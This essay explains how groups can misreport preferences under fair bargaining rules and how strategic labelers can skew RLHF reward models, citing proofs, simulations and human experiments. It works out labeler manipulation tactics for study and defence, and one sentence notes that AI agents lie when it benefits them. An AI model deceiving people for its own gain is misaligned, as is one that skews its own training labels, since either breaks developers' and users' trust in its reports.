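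The conditional utilitarian rule is strategyproof but not efficient. Each of the n groups directs 1/n of the total to whichever of its approved policies has the most approvals overall. If group 5 really approved X and Z, this rule would give W 60%, X 20%, and Y and Z 10% each. A split of 70% for W and 30% for X would be better for group 1 and just as good for the others.

### The incentive ratio

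Under a fair and efficient rule, some lies will benefit the group that tells them. The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which any group can multiply its true payoff by lying, across all possible true preferences and all possible reports from the other groups.

In the five-group ballots above, the Nash rule gives W 74% and X and Y 13% each when group 5 reports honestly, so group 5 gets 0.87. Its lie raises that to 1, a factor of 1.15. The egalitarian rule, in the version that raises the smallest payoff as far as possible and then the next smallest, gives W half and X and Y a quarter each for the same honest report. Group 5 then gets 0.75, and the same lie raises its payoff by a factor of 1.33.

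*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) works out the incentive ratios of four rules for approval ballots. The paper is about dividing a budget among projects, but the same mathematics applies to dividing probability among policies. The Nash rule has an incentive ratio of 2 when any number of groups and policies is allowed. With only a few groups, the largest possible gain is smaller.

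For the egalitarian rule, the ratio grows with the number of policies, m. It can't exceed m, because an equal split over all the policies would give every group at least 1/m, and the egalitarian rule never gives any group less than that. Aziz and colleagues also construct ballots with which one group multiplies its payoff by (m − 2)/2. In the version with 10 policies and 16 groups, the rule splits everything equally among four policies when all ballots are honest. The group approves one of those four and all six of the others, so its payoff is 0.25. If it claims to approve just one of the six, the rule divides everything among those six instead, and the group's payoff rises to 1.

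The other two rules give each group control of 1/n of the total. The maximum payment rule finds the policy with the most approvals, gives it the shares of all the groups that approve it, removes those groups, and repeats with the rest. The fair utilitarian rule works similarly but gives growing weight to groups whose shares haven't yet been assigned. Both guarantee every group at least 1/n, so neither rule's ratio can exceed n. In bad cases the ratio reaches roughly n/4 under the maximum payment rule and n/2 under the fair utilitarian rule.

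The result for the egalitarian rule also covers the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. On approval ballots, a group's disagreement payoff is 0 and its best payoff is 1, since the mediator could put all the weight on a policy the group approves. A group's payoff therefore equals the fraction of its largest possible gain that it receives. If the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises the smallest fraction as far as possible and then the next smallest, it picks the same outcome as the egalitarian rule. Letting groups report detailed utilities gives them more ways to lie, so it can't lower the ratio.

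### Why the Nash rule limits the gain to a factor of two

When one group lies, the true payoff of each of the n groups changes by some factor from what it would be if everyone were honest. Under the Nash rule, these factors add up to at most n. If they added up to more, a small move from the honest outcome toward the outcome after the lie would raise the product of the true payoffs, but the honest outcome already maximizes that product. So a group can double its payoff only if the other groups' factors add up to n − 2 or less.

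Aziz and colleagues show that one group can do only limited harm to the others. If the mediator left that group out, the Nash rule would give the others their largest possible product of payoffs. Including the group lowers that product by at most a factor of e, about 2.72, whatever the group reports. The product of the others' factors is therefore at least 1/e. Numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal, so the others' factors sum to more than n − 2. This means the liar's own factor is less than 2.

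Using the exact limit for n groups instead of e tightens the result to 2 − 1/n, which is 1.5 for two groups. The gains from lying in the earlier examples were smaller. A raised its payoff by a factor of 1.22 by hiding its risk aversion in the one-setting example, and by a factor of at most 1.11 by understating how much it valued the compromise in the three-option example.

The proof covers more than approval ballots, since it works for any utility function that is concave and never negative, such as √x or a straight line. A mediator can therefore let groups describe their preferences in much more detail without weakening the guarantee.

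Aziz and colleagues prove that no rule that satisfies average fair share can have a ratio below 2. Under this condition, if a set of groups all approve some common policy, their average payoff must be at least the set's share of all the groups. For example, suppose nine groups approve only X, eight approve Y1, Y2 and Y3, and three approve X together with one of the Ys, a different one each. The Nash rule gives X 57% and each Y about 14%, so the group that approves X and Y1 gets a payoff of 0.71. If that group stops approving X, the rule puts all of the eight groups' support behind Y1, because they are indifferent among the Ys and the group's ballot breaks the tie. X then gets 55%, Y1 gets 45%, and the group's true payoff rises to 1, a factor of 1.4. In larger versions of this example, the factor approaches 2.

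The same lower limit applies to every rule that maximizes the sum of some strictly concave function of the payoffs. It also applies to efficient rules that meet a milder fairness condition, if they treat all groups alike, treat all policies alike, and give the same outcome when a policy that got no share is removed. A mediator can bring the ratio below 2 by blending the Nash outcome with an equal split over all the policies, but only by making the groups' preferences almost irrelevant. With ten policies, a blend that gives the Nash outcome a weight of 1/11 has a ratio between 1.2 and 1.33.

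### Lies that the limit doesn't cover

The limit of 2 does not apply if groups can report their disagreement payoffs. The proof requires every reported payoff to be 0 or more, so a group can't appear to lose more than its whole gain when the others get their way. In the example with one group against four, A broke this condition by claiming a disagreement payoff of 0.5, which tripled the payoff it actually received. A's reported gain was 0.1 at the setting of 0.6 that the Nash rule picked, and would have been −0.5 at the setting of 0 that the others wanted. A therefore appeared to lose six times its gain if the setting moved from 0.6 to 0.

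A group can also get around the limit by claiming that a policy is worse than no agreement. In the three-option example, A reported −9 for both the compromise and B's favorite and raised its payoff from 0.6 to 0.95. This 1.58-fold increase exceeds the limit for two groups with honest disagreement payoffs of 0. The limit holds only if the mediator fixes the disagreement payoffs and treats every available policy as at least as good as no agreement.

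Several groups can also lie together. Aziz and colleagues show that under the Nash rule, no set of groups can misreport so that every member more than doubles its payoff. But one member can gain much more than that if its partners only need to end up no worse off. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* that when groups divide goods for private use, a member of a coalition of c groups can multiply its payoff by up to c + 1. A coalition of three could therefore quadruple one member's payoff.

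The proof for shared policies gives the same limit, because the factors of the c liars add up to less than 2c, and if c − 1 of them are at least 1, the last is less than c + 1. Hospitals in one chain, for instance, might accept such an arrangement, particularly if the winner can repay the others elsewhere.

Rules with the same incentive ratio for a single liar can differ when groups collude. Huang and colleagues compared the Nash rule with a procedure in which groups take turns picking indivisible goods. Both have an incentive ratio of 2 when one group lies. But when two or more groups collude under the turn-taking procedure, one member's gain has no upper limit, even though no other member loses.

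### What happens in typical cases

An incentive ratio describes the worst case, which may be rare. Aziz and colleagues therefore simulated 10 to 100 groups voting on 10 policies. They generated ballots in three ways, with 1,000 sets of ballots for each method and number of groups. In the first method, each group approved each policy with 30% probability. In the second, groups and policies were random points in a ball, and groups approved the policies near them. In the third, groups had noisy copies of a common ranking and approved a random number of policies from the top. For every set of ballots, the researchers tried every false ballot for every group and recorded the largest gain.

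The table shows the results for 100 groups, with the range across the three versions.

| Rule | Worst-case ratio | Sets of ballots where some group can gain | Average largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2 | 100% | 1.11–1.18 |
| Egalitarian (and Kalai–Smorodinsky) | grows with the number of policies | 97–100% | 1.73–1.74 |
| Maximum payment | grows with the number of groups | 89–99% | 1.29–2.52 |
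| Fair utilitarian | grows with the number of groups | 70–92% | 1.10–1.17 |

Under the Nash rule, some group could nearly always gain by lying, but no group in the simulations multiplied its payoff by more than 1.64. Under the egalitarian rule, groups could gain by lying about as often, and the gains were far larger. They usually did this by free-riding, where a group approves only the acceptable policies that had received nothing and relies on others to support the rest. Results were most erratic under the maximum payment rule, where one group multiplied its payoff by 37. The fair utilitarian rule did much better than its worst case suggests.

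A shared AI model is more likely to involve ten groups than a hundred, and the results are similar with ten. The largest factor by which a group could gain from lying averaged 1.15 to 1.20 under the Nash rule and 1.50 to 1.64 under the egalitarian rule. These numbers are for the group that could gain most in each vote, so a typical group would gain less. They are also based on the assumptions that the lying group knows all the other ballots and that groups can lie only about which policies they approve.

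### How easily a group can find a profitable lie

The Nash rule does poorly on how often a group can gain by lying but well on how much the group can gain. Neither figure accounts for whether a real group would find the lie. Huang and colleagues argue that a ratio of 2 is reassuring because it assumes a liar who knows everyone's preferences and can solve a hard optimization problem. But the optimization is easy when there are few policies. With ten policies, a group that knows the other ballots has only 1,022 false ones to try, and a computer can check them all, so the bigger obstacle is knowing what the other groups report.

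Troyan and Morrill (2020) proposed a test for lies that don't require knowing what the others will report. A lie is obvious if it improves a group's best or worst possible result across everything the others might report. In *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, Psomas and Verma (2022) applied the test to rules for allocating items that can't be split. They proved that maximizing the product of payoffs and maximizing the smallest payoff are both obviously manipulable.

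In one example, three agents share four items, and the first agent values them at 3.9, 3, 2 and 0.9. If it reports honestly, at worst it gets only the third item, worth 2. This happens when the second agent wants only the second item and the third agent values the first item at 2 and the last at 1. If the first agent instead reports values of 2, 2, 1 and 1, it always gets items it actually values at more than 2 in total. Against the same opponents, it gets the third and fourth items, worth 2.9. An agent can work this out without knowing anything about the others. By contrast, maximizing the sum of payoffs passes the test with three or more agents, if the mediator first scales each agent's values to add up to 1 and breaks ties suitably.

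The Nash rule passes the test, however, when groups share a mix of policies and use approval ballots. An honest group always gets at least 1/n, and no false ballot can guarantee it more, because all the others might approve only one policy that the group dislikes. An honest group's best case is 1, the maximum. Psomas and Verma found similarly that when items are allocated by lottery, lying can't improve an agent's worst case under any rule that gives each agent at least 1/n of its value for all the items.

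A false disagreement payoff fails the test if only one group can claim one. In the example with one group against four, claiming a disagreement payoff of 0.5 guarantees a setting of at least 0.5, while an honest report gives 0.2.

Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, measure the smallest number of other participants whose reports a group must know to have a safe lie, meaning one that can help and can never hurt. If the rule is strategyproof, the measure equals n, the total number of participants. In an auction where the highest bidder pays its own bid, it is 0, because an honest bid never earns anything, so bidding slightly below one's true value can't do worse. If the winner instead pays a weighted average of its own bid and the second-highest, a bidder has to know all the other bids to lie safely.

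The earlier examples suggest that, under the bargaining rules, the number of opponents' reports a group must know to lie safely depends on the kind of lie. In the one-setting example, if the mediator accepts only concave utility functions, A can safely hide its risk aversion without knowing anything about B's report. To safely understate the value of a compromise, A has to know the value B reports. When every group can claim a fallback, a group has to know what all its opponents will claim to safely inflate its own.

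## Misreporting through preference labels used in training

In the examples so far, each group gave the mediator numbers. AI developers mostly collect preference labels and estimate the numbers from them. Their standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns from the labels to predict which of two responses people will prefer, and the developer then trains the AI to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Groups can misreport their preferences through the labels they supply, without stating a number.

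### How comparisons become rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives the probability that a person prefers response a to response b when the two are worth r(a) and r(b) to that person:

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The person's chance of picking each response depends only on the gap r(a) − r(b). With no gap, they pick each response half the time. A gap of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of picking the better response, and a gap of 1.5 gives an 82% chance.

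To fit the model, the developer finds the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. Suppose a group compares a and b 100 times and picks a 62 times. The best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln(62/38), or 0.49, because the formula then gives exactly 62%. If the group picks a 82 times, the fitted gap is 1.52. If it picks a every time, no finite gap fits best, so training methods cap the rewards or penalize large ones.

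The fitted reward gap between two responses depends on how consistently a group picks one over the other. A group with a true gap of 0.5 can pass for one with a gap of 1.5 by picking its preferred response 82 times out of 100 instead of 62, which doesn't require any extra labels in favor of the worse response. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* counts labelers as truthful only if they pick each response as often as their true rewards imply. By that definition, someone who always picks the response they like more is misreporting, even though none of their labels is false.

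A group of several people can also exaggerate if its members agree to vote with their majority. The formula treats a 62% share the same whether every member wavers or 38% of the members disagree with the rest, so voting together makes the group appear to care far more.

Labelers' consistency is a doubtful measure of how strongly they hold a preference, even when nobody is strategic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found in two datasets that labelers' inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful.

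### Whether to answer more or less consistently

Whether a group should make its labels more or less consistent depends on how the developer combines the rewards. If A's values in the three-option example (1, 0.6 and 0) are rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, an honest A picks its favorite over B's 73% of the time.

If the developer trains on the sum of the groups' rewards, A gains by answering more consistently. If it picks its favorite over B's 88% of the time and makes its other answers more consistent to match, all its estimated rewards double and it gets its favorite outright. Under the egalitarian rule, which favors groups with small estimated rewards, A gains by answering more randomly. Picking its favorite over B's only 62% of the time halves its estimated rewards and raises its true payoff from 0.6 to 0.75. Neither distortion changes the outcome under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky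 rule, as long as the payoff from no agreement stays at 0, because the scale of a group's rewards doesn't affect either rule.

Under those two rules, A has to distort some answers more than others. If B is honest, A benefits under both rules from making the compromise look worth 0.45 instead of 0.6. To do this, it picks its favorite over the compromise 63% of the time instead of 60%, and the compromise over B's favorite 61% of the time instead of 65%. With 200 labels per pair, chance alone often causes differences of three or four percentage points, so a mediator would struggle to spot the lie even if it knew A's honest rates.

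### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons show how much a group prefers one response to another, but not how much it prefers either to having no agreement. Group A's labels would be the same whether its disagreement payoff was 0 or 0.5, so that payoff has to be determined some other way.

Preference labels don't determine the zero point of a reward scale, so a modeling assumption usually sets it. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, apply the Nash rule to rewards estimated from labels. The rule multiplies payoffs, so they must be positive, and the researchers ensure this by adding the same constant to every reward. The constant cancels out of every comparison, but as they point out, it can change which policy wins.

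Suppose policy X gives group A a reward of 1 and group B a reward of 0.1, while policy Y gives each group 0.4. If the developer must pick one of them, the Nash rule picks Y, because 0.4 × 0.4 is more than 1 × 0.1. Adding 1 to every reward makes the products 2.2 for X and 1.96 for Y, so the rule picks X instead. Adding 1 has the same effect as lowering every group's disagreement payoff by 1. With a very large constant, the Nash rule makes nearly the same choices as a sum of rewards and no longer protects against groups that exaggerate the scale of their rewards.

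The egalitarian rule has a similar problem because it requires knowing which group is worst off. If a developer fits a separate reward model for each group, adding 1 to every score in one model makes that group look better off without changing how well the model fits the group's labels.

The mediator can measure the disagreement payoff if the comparisons can include the disagreement outcome. If the old assistant would stay in service without an agreement, labelers can compare its responses with those of the new candidates. But groups can lie in these comparisons too. If the old assistant is worth nothing to A, an honest A prefers the compromise to it 65% of the time. If A instead picks the compromise about 52% of the time, and shifts its other answers about the old assistant to match, its fallback appears to be worth 0.5. A reward model that scores responses by their features limits this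 lie, because raising the scores of the old assistant's responses also raises the scores of similar new ones.

If the alternative is having no assistant, labelers have no reply to compare against. Using a blank reply instead measures how much a person loses when one answer is missing, which differs from how much they would lose without the assistant.

### Training methods that use bargaining objectives

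Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels, which can hide a compromise. Zhong and colleagues give an example like the three-option one, in which half the population ranks three responses in one order and the other half ranks them in reverse. The pooled labels split evenly on every pair, so a single reward model scores the compromise the same as either extreme. If the developer records which group gave each label and fits one reward function per group, the Nash and egalitarian rules both select the compromise.

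Zhong and colleagues prove guarantees on how close their method comes to the best policy with a limited number of labels, for Nash, egalitarian and sum-of-rewards objectives. The method evaluates each policy under the least favorable rewards consistent with the labels, so it doesn't favor a policy based on little evidence. The guarantees assume that the developer knows which group each label comes from and that the groups don't answer strategically.

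*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is the egalitarian counterpart and doesn't require knowing the groups in advance. Its algorithm assigns each labeler to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices, refits the models and repeats. It then trains the AI step by step, each time raising the score of the group currently worst off.

In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of labelers. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices with 42% accuracy, worse than guessing. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with that reward model beat its version from before this training in 45% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences. With the egalitarian objective, the figure was 60%.

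This way of finding groups gives labelers another reason to label strategically. The egalitarian objective protects a small cluster as much as a large one, so a faction that labels distinctively enough to get its own cluster may gain more influence than its size would give it in pooled training.

Later work mostly reduces the computation these objectives need or finds them in other training procedures. *MPO* (2025) combines policies that developers have already trained for different preferences, and shows that the egalitarian objective generalizes training on a weighted sum of rewards. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that applies Nash bargaining between objectives at each training step, with an unchanged model as the disagreement outcome. An objective that would improve little gets a larger weight, up to a cap.

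Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, found that a training process with no bargaining step can produce a Nash bargaining outcome. A developer draws many responses from a model, selects among them using one of two groups' reward functions, chosen at random, and retrains the model on the selected responses. Under certain conditions, after many rounds, the model splits its responses between the two groups' favorites. If the developer uses the first group's function with probability q, that group's share approaches q, the same share a Nash bargaining rule weighted by q would choose.

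The match is exact only if neither group's reward function boosts the other group's favorites. If the developer uses each function half the time, and each group honestly prefers its own kind of response to the other's 83% of the time, the shares are equal. If the first group instead pretends to prefer its own kind every time, the paper's update formula gives it a share of 62.5%.

Some methods named after Nash involve no bargaining. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* describes a family of them that look for a Nash equilibrium between two policies, meaning a policy that no rival beats in head-to-head comparisons. These methods assume everyone shares one set of preferences, so there are no separate groups to bargain.

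No developer appears to have trained a released model with a bargaining objective among groups, so these results about bargaining objectives so far describe proposals and small experiments. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, "to our preferences". According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), they also screened labelers using a threshold of 75% agreement with their own judgments.

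### What one strategic labeler can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows with small examples that neither of the two 2024 methods is strategyproof. In one example, two labelers judge responses by two features. Labeler 1's true payoff is a response's score on the first feature, and labeler 2's is its score on the second. Response a scores 0.5 on both features, while response b scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second.

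If both labelers are honest, response a has the larger sum of payoffs, 1 against 0.75. But if labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as it likes the first, a appears to be worth 0 to labeler 1, while b still appears to be worth 0.75. The reported sums become 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b, so b wins, and labeler 1's true payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75. To tell this lie in a direct comparison of the two responses, labeler 1 only has to pick b 68% of the time instead of 56%.

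The paper gives figures only for the sum of rewards. The table extends the example to the three bargaining rules, assuming that the AI can mix the two responses and that both labelers get 0 if they don't reach an agreement.

| Objective | How often the AI gives b (honest → lie) | Labeler 1's true payoff | Labeler 2's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0% → 100% | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.5 → 0 |
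| Nash | 0% → 50% | 0.5 → 0.625 | 0.5 → 0.25 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 25% → 50% | 0.5625 → 0.625 | 0.375 → 0.25 |
| Egalitarian | 0% → 40% | 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.5 → 0.3 |

The bargaining rules limit the damage because they always take labeler 2's payoff into account. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules guarantee an honest party at least half of its best payoff, so labeler 2, whose best payoff is 0.5, gets at least 0.25. Labeler 1 gains least from misreporting under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, partly because its higher best payoff already gives it an advantage under that rule when both labelers are honest.

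The protection weakens if labeler 1 can make response a look worse than no agreement. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature twice as much as it likes the first, response a appears to be worth −0.5. Labeler 1's true payoff then rises to 0.675 under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules and 0.643 under the egalitarian rule, and stronger claims bring it close to 0.75.

The protection also weakens if the developer adds a constant to the rewards, as Zhong and colleagues do. In their version, which allows only one fixed response to each prompt, labeler 1's original lie would make the Nash rule choose b when there is a single prompt, as the sum rule does.

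MaxMin-RLHF can also be manipulated in a similar example, in which labeler 2 cares equally about both features. Without mixing, the same lie by labeler 1 changes the response from a to b and raises labeler 1's payoff from 0.5 to 0.75.

A single strategic labeler can also harm others far more than it helps itself. The paper proves that when a developer maximizes the sum of rewards, one liar can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. Suppose four labelers each value response a at 0.25 and response b at 0, while a fifth values a at 0 and b at 0.01. Response b also has a lot of some feature that none of them cares about. The fifth labeler pretends to value that feature so much that b appears to be worth slightly more to that labeler than a is worth to the other four combined. The developer then picks b, so the liar gains 0.01 and the total true payoff falls from 1 to 0.01.

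The fifth labeler really does prefer b and lies only about the scale of that preference. If the rules can mix a and b, and failing to agree is worth 0, the Nash rule would choose b a fifth of the time and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule half the time, whether or not the labeler lied. Under the egalitarian rule the lie would backfire, cutting b's share from 96% to 20%. But that rule does nearly as much harm when everybody is honest, because a labeler who can never get more than 0.01 almost always looks worst off. If the developer adds a constant as large as Zhong and colleagues require, the Nash rule becomes vulnerable to the lie, which raises b's share from 0% to 20%.

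Strategyproof training is possible, but the same paper proves that it can perform much worse than the best policy. The paper therefore proposes a method based on medians that is only approximately strategyproof. Other researchers propose paying labelers in ways that reward truthful answers.

### Pooled labels and the Borda count

Developers who pool labels also combine preferences by a rule, even if they never chose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a standard reward model trained on pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons a response wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels spread evenly over all pairs of responses, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

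The Borda count largely ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another. The researchers imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, even though the majority gains only a little from this and low-income students lose a lot.

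Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards misreporting. Suppose 60% of the labels come from group A, which ranks three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, and 40% come from group B, which ranks them Y, X, Z. With honest labels, X wins 80% of its comparisons on average, Y wins 70% and Z wins none, so the reward model ranks X first. If group B instead claims to prefer Z to X, X's average falls to 60% while Y's stays at 70%, so the reward model ranks Y, group B's favorite, first.

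If several groups try this, they can all end up worse off. Suppose three equally large groups each have a different favorite, and all consider a fourth response, Z, the worst. To hurt its rivals, each group claims that Z is its second choice. Z then wins two-thirds of its comparisons and each favorite wins 44%, so the reward model gives its highest score to the response that every group likes least.

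To lie in this way, labelers need to know something about how the developer combines the labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says that labelers become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, and suggests replacing Borda-like averaging with voting rules that are harder to manipulate.

The result also depends on how the trained model picks its answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a developer who searches for the response with the highest score. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that chooses between two responses at random, with the higher-scoring one more likely to be chosen. It proves that, on average, each person fares as if the model answered every question the way a randomly drawn labeler would. The proof assumes that rewards are weighted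 sums of known features and that the questions in training are like those in use.

If labelers always pick the response they prefer, pooled training is then strategyproof. Group B's false preference for Z over X no longer helps Y. It only makes the model choose Z 40% of the time when the options are X and Z, though group B prefers X.

If honest labelers don't always pick the same response, however, a group can again gain influence by exaggerating. Suppose a group supplies 40% of the labels on a question and the other labelers split evenly. If the group picks its preferred response 62% of the time, the model gives that response about 55% of the time. If the group picks it every time, the model gives it 70% of the time. A group that wants influence therefore has an incentive to answer with complete consistency, which pushes labels toward the case in which the method is strategyproof.

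As with other strategyproof lotteries, the model can miss good compromises. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, answering like a randomly drawn labeler achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total payoff. In their data on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the loss was limited, and smaller where people agreed more.

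## Evidence that people distort answers to steer a shared system

People answer differently when they know their answers will train an AI. In the experiments that show this most clearly, people gave up a little money so that the AI would treat people fairly, whereas the lies in bargaining theory benefit the liar. Self-serving lies are easier to find in experiments where people report how much they value things. AI agents also lie this way, mostly when it benefits them.

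### Training an AI in a bargaining game

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing, so a responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero.

The researchers recruited 217 people online to respond to 24 offers each, ranging from $1 to $6. Half learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and the others heard nothing about training. The first group rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less), but the two groups treated fair offers about the same. The reported test statistics imply a fairly small gap of about 0.36 standard deviations on the unfair offers.

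The trainers may have been acting strategically, turning down $3 today to teach the AI to offer $5 next time, much as a bargaining group might overstate the least it would accept. To test this, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment with 339 people and added a group whose AI would only face other participants. This group had nothing to gain from a generous AI, but it rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves. Both groups rejected them more often than a control group that trained no AI, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

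Participants in these experiments lost little money by being fair. Their bonus was 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents. They also didn't know how the AI would learn from their choices. Groups that bargain over a shared assistant would have more at stake and might know exactly how it learns.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported the same change in behavior across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. They then invited participants back and told them their answers would no longer train anything. The former trainers kept up their new behavior, which the researchers attribute to habit. People who distort answers only to steer a system should stop once their answers no longer affect it.

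In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Kool says the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives.

In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) gave people a better reason to be strategic. Some participants learned that they were training an AI responder, which would later answer proposals from them or from other participants. A selfish trainer who expects to make proposals to the AI should accept low offers, because this earns money now and teaches the AI to accept low offers later. Across three experiments, the trainers rejected unfair offers instead of distorting the training data for profit.

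Self-interest did matter in another experiment. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, studied people whose choices trained an algorithm that would affect later participants' payoffs. Knowing this made them choose equal splits more often, but only if the algorithm's future choices could also hurt them.

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decisions counted in training an algorithm. When they counted for less, people chose more selfishly, and the trained models favored selfish decisions. Because the incentives hadn't changed, the researchers attribute this to a diluted sense of responsibility. If the same holds for preference labels, people whose answers are pooled with thousands of others may make less effort to teach the AI to behave well.

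### Lying about a preference or wanting a better AI

A participant might reject a $2 offer while training an AI but normally accept it. That rejection would mislead a developer who wants to predict how the person plays, but it would be an honest answer about how the person wants the AI to play. A participant who sincerely wants a fair AI hasn't misreported anything in the sense used by the bargaining models.

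One way to tell sincere preferences from strategic exaggeration is to ask people what they would answer if their answers alone determined the AI's behavior. Only those who were exaggerating would change their answers, because they would no longer have other people's reports to offset. For example, when a mediator averages the reports, a group that wants a setting of 0.2 reports 0 only because other groups report higher numbers. The 2025 result of Klockmann and colleagues looks more like sincerity, since people chose less selfishly when their decisions counted for more.

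Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, or make up a preference on the spot from whatever cues they see. Such answers aren't lies, but they don't show what people want either. In their data, leaving out the most inconsistent labelers moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A mediator who saw one group's ratings move that far could easily mistake the change for manipulation.

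Some users of recommendation systems hide their preferences to influence what they are shown. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an experiment with a custom music player. The researchers varied what participants knew about the recommendation algorithm and how their actions affected later outcomes. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they already adapt their behavior to such algorithms in daily life. Some ignore content they like so that the system won't recommend too much of it.

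These users misreported their preferences by hiding what they liked, and had worked out for themselves how the algorithm would react to a true report. But each user gets a separate feed, so hiding a preference doesn't disadvantage anyone else. The behavior shows that people will mislead an algorithm that overreacts, which is less serious than misleading a mediator to another group's disadvantage.

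### Reporting values for goods

In *The Limitations of Fair Division*, Schneider and Krämer (2004) report an experiment in which people lied at a partner's expense. They recruited 119 people at the University of Konstanz to divide a pen, a lighter and a mug with a partner. Under two of the three procedures tested, each person spread 100 points over the items, and each item went to whoever gave it more points.

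The two procedures differ in how the winners compensate the losers. Under adjusted Knaster, the person with the higher point total pays the other enough to make the totals equal. Because everybody has 100 points, both people end up with the same percentage of the value they reported for all three items, so the procedure works much like the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Under proportional Knaster, each person pays the other person half the shop price of every item they win, whatever points they reported.

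Schneider and Krämer give an example in which one person values the pen, lighter and mug at 6, 67 and 27 points, and the other at 5, 34 and 61. Under adjusted Knaster, the first person wins the pen and the lighter, worth 73 points, and pays the other 6 points, so both end up with 67. If the first person sees the other's points and reports 6, 35 and 59, the items go to the same people, but the first person appears to have won only 41 points and receives 10 instead of paying 6. The true value of that result is 83, so the first person gains 16 points by appearing harder to satisfy, as in the bargaining examples.

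Participants could see their partner's points. About half wrote down their own points first and could then change them, and most of that half did.

| | Adjusted Knaster | Proportional Knaster |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their points after seeing the partner's | 17 of 20 | 14 of 19 |
| Average payoff if everyone had followed the procedure (German marks) | 17.32 | 17.50 |
| Actual average payoff (German marks) | 20.11 | 17.89 |
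| Kept compensation they owed | 12 of 18 | 10 of 30 |
| Both sides would have received at least half of the money value | 75% | 68% |
| Both sides actually did | 18% | 29% |

Breaking the rules raised the average payoff by 16% under adjusted Knaster and by 2% under proportional Knaster. Some of this gain came from keeping compensation, an option that participants learned about only at the end, so misreporting points alone raised payoffs by less. Reported points don't affect the payments under proportional Knaster, which may explain the small gain. Yet nearly as many people changed their points under that procedure as under adjusted Knaster.

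Schneider and Krämer also report that both procedures became much less efficient, but they measure efficiency by adding up the points people reported. When people deliberately lower their points for an item they expect to win, that total falls even if the item still goes to the person who wants it more. The drop in the number of even outcomes is better evidence of harm.

The researchers made up the partner in this experiment, including the partner's points, so nobody lied in response. Participants had the kind of information that a group would have if it saw every other report before sending its own.

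A later experiment with two goods and real opponents tested adjusted winner, the procedure that adjusted Knaster simplifies, to see how much people misreport when they know more or less about each other. When both players knew they wanted the same good, the results were close to efficient, but only about a third were envy-free, meaning that neither player envied the other's share. With less information, players bid more strategically, yet the number of envy-free results doubled and efficiency rose. When players knew they wanted different goods, they misreported their values dramatically but still reached nearly the best possible results.

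False reports did little damage when each player could have the good it wanted more, as in the earlier example of groups dividing daytime and nighttime hours. Groups that want to move one shared setting in opposite directions are more like the players who wanted the same good, and they have no second good to trade.

### Misreporting when it doesn't pay

In bargaining experiments, buyers usually bid less than they would pay and sellers ask for more than they would accept, which is normally optimal in theory. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* documents people who keep doing this even when it is a dominated strategy, meaning that some other choice is never worse and sometimes better.

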